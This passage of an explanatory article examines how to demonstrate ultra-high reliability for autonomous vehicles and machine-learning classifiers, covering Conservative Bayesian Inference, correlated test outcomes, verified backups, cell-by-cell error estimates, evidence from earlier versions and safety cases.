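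The single-death row matters most for a company that relies on strong prior confidence. Under Zhao's method, the company could reach 95% confidence after 69 million miles, but if one death then occurred, it would need another 1.5 billion. RAND's method would require only 435 million miles in total.

Zhao and colleagues agree with Kalra and Paddock's main practical conclusion, that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well. Their CBI method adds a way to count evidence from outside road testing. For example, a well-verified braking system can raise θ in CBI, but RAND's formula cannot take it into account. The resulting reduction in required test miles is only as credible as the case for θ, and 90% confidence that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers is hard to justify before it has been on the road.

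### Are the miles independent?

Both methods assume that the outcomes of different miles are independent, but a sudden change in the weather can cause a series of mistakes, and an easy test route can produce a long run of successes.

Salako and Zhao allow for this by treating the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another as a second unknown, alongside the failure rate. If this probability is higher than the failure rate, failures cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case, the outcome never changes during the test. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would then pass with probability 0.9999, whether the test had ten demands or ten billion, so a clean record would be almost no evidence of its reliability.

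If an assessor gives this kind of clustering any probability at all, the conservative confidence rises as the clean record grows, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. Even a vehicle that meets its goal has some chance of a death in each independent mile, so a long enough clean run is harder to explain by good design than by tests that were too easy or failures that nobody detected.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find the same pattern for autonomous vehicles, with a goal of 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile and a claim of 10⁻⁸. The fall would take billions of miles to matter, since a vehicle at the goal has one death in 10 billion miles on average. A more immediate problem is that the suspicion puts a ceiling on confidence. In the earlier example with 90% prior confidence, a 1% suspicion of clustering raises the requirement from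 69 million miles to about 82 million. With a 5% suspicion, confidence can never exceed 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or 94.7%, so no amount of clean driving reaches 95%. (These figures apply their model to Zhao's example and are not in the paper.)

A few failures can then eventually support more confidence than none. Isolated deaths separated by very long safe stretches are evidence that the outcomes are not stuck repeating, which allows confidence to approach certainty. Each death still adds greatly to the mileage required, and consecutive failures add more.

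### Are the records detailed enough?

The calculations also assume that the log contains everything relevant about each failure. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that decides whether to override a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, and a coarse log may record that it failed but not how. They reuse the numbers from Zhao's 2019 example, but count the monitor's decisions instead of miles.

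Knowing the type of error makes no difference if the monitor never fails, but it can matter enormously after one failure. If the assessor has set a floor only on the overall failure rate, their stated beliefs allow for a good monitor that makes only one of the two types of error. If the log then shows an error of the other type, it proves under the worst prior that the monitor is bad, and no number of later successes restores any confidence. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can still regain confidence from later successes.

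Setting a separate floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type of error makes recovery possible in both cases, but recovery can still take about a thousand times as many decisions when the type is known. The assessor with the less detailed log therefore reaches the more favourable conclusion, even though both used a method designed to be conservative. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of error types consistent with the log and reporting the lowest confidence.

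## Where can confidence before testing come from?

In the 69-million-mile example, most of the confidence came from the prior rather than the road test. Zhao therefore wants assessors to combine test results with evidence they can examine in advance, such as how engineers designed the system, what they verified and how similar systems performed. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a company needs good reason to believe a vehicle is safe before testing it on public roads.

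They suggest that an assessor start with the fraction of past systems that, after similar verification, proved free of dangerous faults over long use. The assessor then lowers this figure to allow for doubts about the data, and raises it if the new system runs without failure in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini found this kind of evidence too weak for ultra-high reliability, partly because nobody could say which past systems were similar enough. The evidence is most convincing for small conventional components, and Zhao's main proposal is to make safety depend on such a component.

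### Backups simple enough to verify

A safety subsystem is a simpler backup or monitor, ideally without machine learning, that prevents harm when the main system fails. It might only need to bring a vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can write requirements for that task and check the code against them, which they cannot do for a trained network. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the vehicle can switch to a low-risk fallback when the monitor rejects a planned manoeuvre.

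As with programs written by separate teams, a main system and a backup that each fail once in 10,000 demands fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent. In general,

P(both fail) = P(main system fails) × P(backup fails, given that the main system has failed)

The last factor rises if the same conditions, such as heavy fog, make both systems fail. If the backup fails on one in 100 of the main system's failures, the two fail together once in a million demands. If it fails on all of them, it adds no safety, even though its own probability of failure on demand (pfd) is still 10⁻⁴.

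Measuring the last factor takes as much testing as measuring joint failures directly. To show that it is at most one in 10,000, engineers would have to watch the backup handle about 30,000 of the main system's failures without failing itself, which would take about 300 million demands. Simulating failures takes less effort, but the simulator would have to reproduce whatever makes both systems fail at once.

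In their 2020 paper on neural networks, Zhao and colleagues say that working out how reliable each part must be is an open challenge, because both parts are likely to fail on the same hard demands. The required reliability can also change each time developers retrain the main system.

Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby, whose work they cite, found a partial solution. They consider a backup that may be perfect, meaning free of faults. Whether it is perfect does not depend on the demand, so the main system's pfd can safely be multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect. If the main system's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻⁶. For a small, simple program, perfection may be easier to support than a low failure rate, even though it sounds like a bolder claim.

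A vehicle's backup also has to detect danger, and a monitor that must recognise pedestrians is not simple. Zhao and colleagues say only that such subsystems "could possibly" avoid machine learning. They also accept that a backup cannot prevent every failure.

### Evidence from building the network

The 2020 neural network paper looks for prior confidence in the learned component itself. It sets out a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The central claim concerns the network's pfd, or generalisation error, which Zhao and colleagues split into three parts:

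pfd = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error

The Bayes error is the failure rate of the best possible classifier. It is above zero if, for example, people disagree about what some images show, and developers deal with it when they define the task and collect the data. The approximation error is how much higher the failure rate is for the best network with the chosen architecture. The estimation error is how much higher the trained network's failure rate is than that best network's, and developers reduce it through training. If the best possible classifier fails on 0.5% of inputs, the best network with the chosen architecture on 1.2%, and the trained network on 3%, the Bayes, approximation and estimation errors are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points.

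In practice nobody knows the 1.2% or the 0.5%, which limits what an assessor can do with the formula. Zhao and colleagues suggest that good development might justify some confidence that the approximation and estimation errors are both zero, much as good conventional development might justify some confidence that a program has no faults. They cite research on whether training finds the best possible network, but that research is about fitting the training data, and a network can do that perfectly and still fail on new inputs. They acknowledge that linking most development activities to a number remains an open challenge.

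Their example of robustness verification does give a numerical bound on the pfd. If a network's input is a single value, all possible inputs lie along a line. A verification tool finds an interval around a known input within which the network's label never changes. If that label is right and everything in the interval belongs to the same class, the network makes no mistakes there. If all inputs are equally likely and such intervals cover 99.9% of the line, the pfd is at most 0.001.

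However, the tool might have a bug, or an interval might include inputs that belong to another class. An assessor who gives such problems a 5% chance is 95% confident that the pfd is at most 0.001. Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI) needs a belief in this form, with ε = 0.001 and θ = 0.95. The assessor still has to justify the 5%, which the authors leave to expert judgement and records of how often verification tools go wrong. Covering a line is also far easier than covering the space of all possible images.

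### Estimating a classifier's error cell by cell

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, tried to turn this idea into a working method. They note that the earlier vehicle study showed assessors how to use prior knowledge but not where to get it, and they present their model as a source. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the model to larger problems and to robots.

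Their main worked example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, a rail technology company. The inputs are points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green signals. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all the points in a cell should have the same true label. The closest points with different labels were about 0.004 apart, so the authors divided the square into 250 × 250 cells.
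2. Estimate the operational profile, meaning how likely a real input is to fall in each cell. The authors replace each data point with a smooth bump and add the bumps together.
3. Measure robustness in each cell by generating random points there and counting how often the network gives the wrong label.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by the cell's probability and add up the results.

The sum is the estimated probability of misclassifying a random input. The table compares this estimate with the ordinary test error and an average that treats all cells as equally likely. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. The figures come from the original 2021 paper.

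| Data | Test error | Average over cells | Estimated misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The estimate for the Siemens points is higher than the plain average because the network's mistakes cluster along the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also common. The estimate for the photographs is much higher than the test error because small changes to an image often change the network's answer.

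There is some reason to doubt the low estimates for the artificial points. The method assumes that the data represent real use, in which case the test error already estimates the same probability directly. Yet the new estimate is about a quarter of the test error for the Siemens points and a tenth for the sparse ones. The authors attribute this to the networks' robustness. Another likely cause is that they label cells containing no data by a majority vote of the network's own predictions. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as right. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is largest for the sparse data and smallest for the dense data. The authors call this way of labelling a strong assumption and say that regions of very poor performance would need a detection method or human labelling.

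The stated margin of error may also be too small. For the Siemens points, the authors give an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate. Their formula adds about two standard deviations to the estimate. The published bound matches the table only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound should be about 0.9%.

Images are too large for the method in its original form. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range in just two would give about 10²³⁶ cells. The adapted method therefore compresses each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divides up that smaller space, and tests only some of the cells. The CIFAR-10 estimate covers the 23,000 most probable cells, which take about 43 hours to test at 6.74 seconds each.

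Dong and colleagues say that nobody has a reliable way to estimate an operational profile for images from limited data, to label new test images automatically, or to describe how real inputs vary within a cell. They add that misclassifications within a cell may be too rare to measure efficiently, and that there are far too many cells to test them all. They doubt that any equally rigorous method makes weaker assumptions.

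Even at face value, the estimates range from about one error in 200 inputs to one in four, far above 10⁻¹⁰. They also measure misclassifications rather than deaths. They can support a claim about one component, but a claim about the vehicle also needs an argument about what happens after a misclassification.

### An earlier version's safe record

A developer with a long safe record for one version would like to use it as evidence that the next version is safe. In their 2020 vehicle study, Zhao and colleagues extend CBI to two unknown fatality rates, one for each version. The assessor is still 90% confident that the old version is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and also states how confident they are that the new version is no worse. The same mathematics applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city.

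Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. If the assessor were certain that the new version is no worse, the new version would need no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million according to the paper, though the paper's formula gives 177 million. One sentence in the paper describes the result as showing that the vehicle is "100 times safer than humans", but these mileages are for matching human drivers.

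It seems odd that a new version with a good predecessor could need 170 million miles when the old one needed only 69 million. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version benefited from 90% confidence that it met the goal, and the new version does not simply inherit this. In the worst case, the 10% doubt about the old version and the 20% doubt about the change add up, leaving only 70% confidence in the new one. Starting from 70% with no earlier record, the new version would need 194 million miles, so the old version's 69 million miles save only 17 million. With 99% confidence in the change, they save 60 million. (These savings follow from the paper's formula but are not in the paper.)

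A longer record for the old version can even lower confidence in the new one. The assessor's doubt about the change leaves open the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver. An extremely long run without a death makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, which makes this possibility more likely too.

The method therefore depends on good evidence about the change. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation, rerunning a library of old test cases, and restricting how the network learns. Small doubts add up over many updates. An assessor who is 99% confident that each of ten updates did no harm may be only 90% confident that the latest version is no worse than the first. But Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, note that leaving a system alone may be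 riskier than updating it if engineers have found a critical flaw.

### Joining the evidence

A safety case links these separate pieces of evidence to a claim about the whole system. Dong and colleagues build one for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They first ask what would happen if the information passing between components were wrong, late or missing. For example, a vehicle that misclassifies an object may come too close to it. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to each hazard. From a tolerable probability for the hazard, they work backwards to the highest acceptable misclassification probability, which can be compared with the cell-by-cell estimate. If a hazard requires two components to fail at once, the analyst again has to ask whether their failures are independent.

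The authors found gaps while building the argument. They wanted to base the vehicle's safety target on the record of human divers doing the same work, but the necessary statistics may not exist. They had a reliability model for classification but none for locating objects, detecting them in time or tracking them. In the talk *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, Zhao (2021) described the argument as complete "vertically", from the top claim down to the evidence, but incomplete "horizontally".

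Developers can look for such gaps while still building the system. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) presents AMLAS, a process for gathering safety evidence throughout the development of a learned component. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the safety case as a document that developers review and reissue after each design change.

### Does the prior assume too much?

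The 69-million-mile result starts from 90% confidence that a vehicle causes no more than about one death in 9 billion miles, which is itself an ultra-high reliability claim. Supporting that claim with the same confidence by driving alone would take about 21 billion miles without a death. The prior belief saves 206 million miles of testing compared with RAND's method, so a critic can fairly say that CBI has shifted the difficulty from testing the vehicle to justifying the prior.

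The prior can reduce the required mileage without assuming a hundredfold improvement in safety. An assessor who is 90% confident that the vehicle is twice as safe as human drivers needs 137 million miles of driving, half of RAND's figure. But supporting even this belief by driving would take more than 420 million miles, so the prior reduces the total only if it rests on other evidence.

Zhao and colleagues reply that this confidence can come from verifying a simple backup, as it does in some conventional safety-critical systems. They think assessors can reasonably argue for beliefs of this form, though "not necessarily" for a goal as strict as the one in their example. They also claim less for CBI than the objection supposes. It cannot make a weak prior true, but it keeps the calculation from adding assumptions that nobody has defended. Critics can challenge the stated values of ε and θ,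 and engineers can see what further evidence they need.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much such hidden assumptions can matter. Suppose an assessor wants 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴, the worst prior consistent with them requires 46,861 such tests, about ten times as many. The whole difference comes from the detailed shape of the uniform prior, which the assessor may have had no evidence for.

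This kind of conservatism increases the need for strong evidence. Salako and Muhammad conclude that conservative claims of ultra-high reliability need prior beliefs that strongly influence the result, and that deriving such beliefs from varied evidence needs more research. Zhao and colleagues concede that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. They write that how to support priors strong enough for the safety levels people now want from autonomous vehicles "requires investigation".
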